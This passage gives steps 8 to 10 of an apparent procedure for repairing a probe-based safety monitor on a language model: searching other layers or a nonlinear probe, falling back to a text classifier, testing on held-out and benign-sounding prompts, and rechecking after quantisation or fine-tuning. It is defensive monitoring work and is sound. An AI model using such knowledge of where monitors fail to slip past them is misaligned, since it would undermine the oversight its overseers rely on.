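8. **If the refitted probe also fails, look for the signal elsewhere.** Try other layers and token positions, then a nonlinear probe. If none of them works, withdraw the monitor and use another safeguard, such as a classifier that reads the text.
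9. **Test the repaired monitor on prompts that played no part in the repair.** Include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and measure both rates at the final threshold.
10. **Repeat the benign-prompt check after every change to the weights.** For quantisation alone, this check and a small labelled sample may be enough. After any fine-tuning, however short, run the full list.
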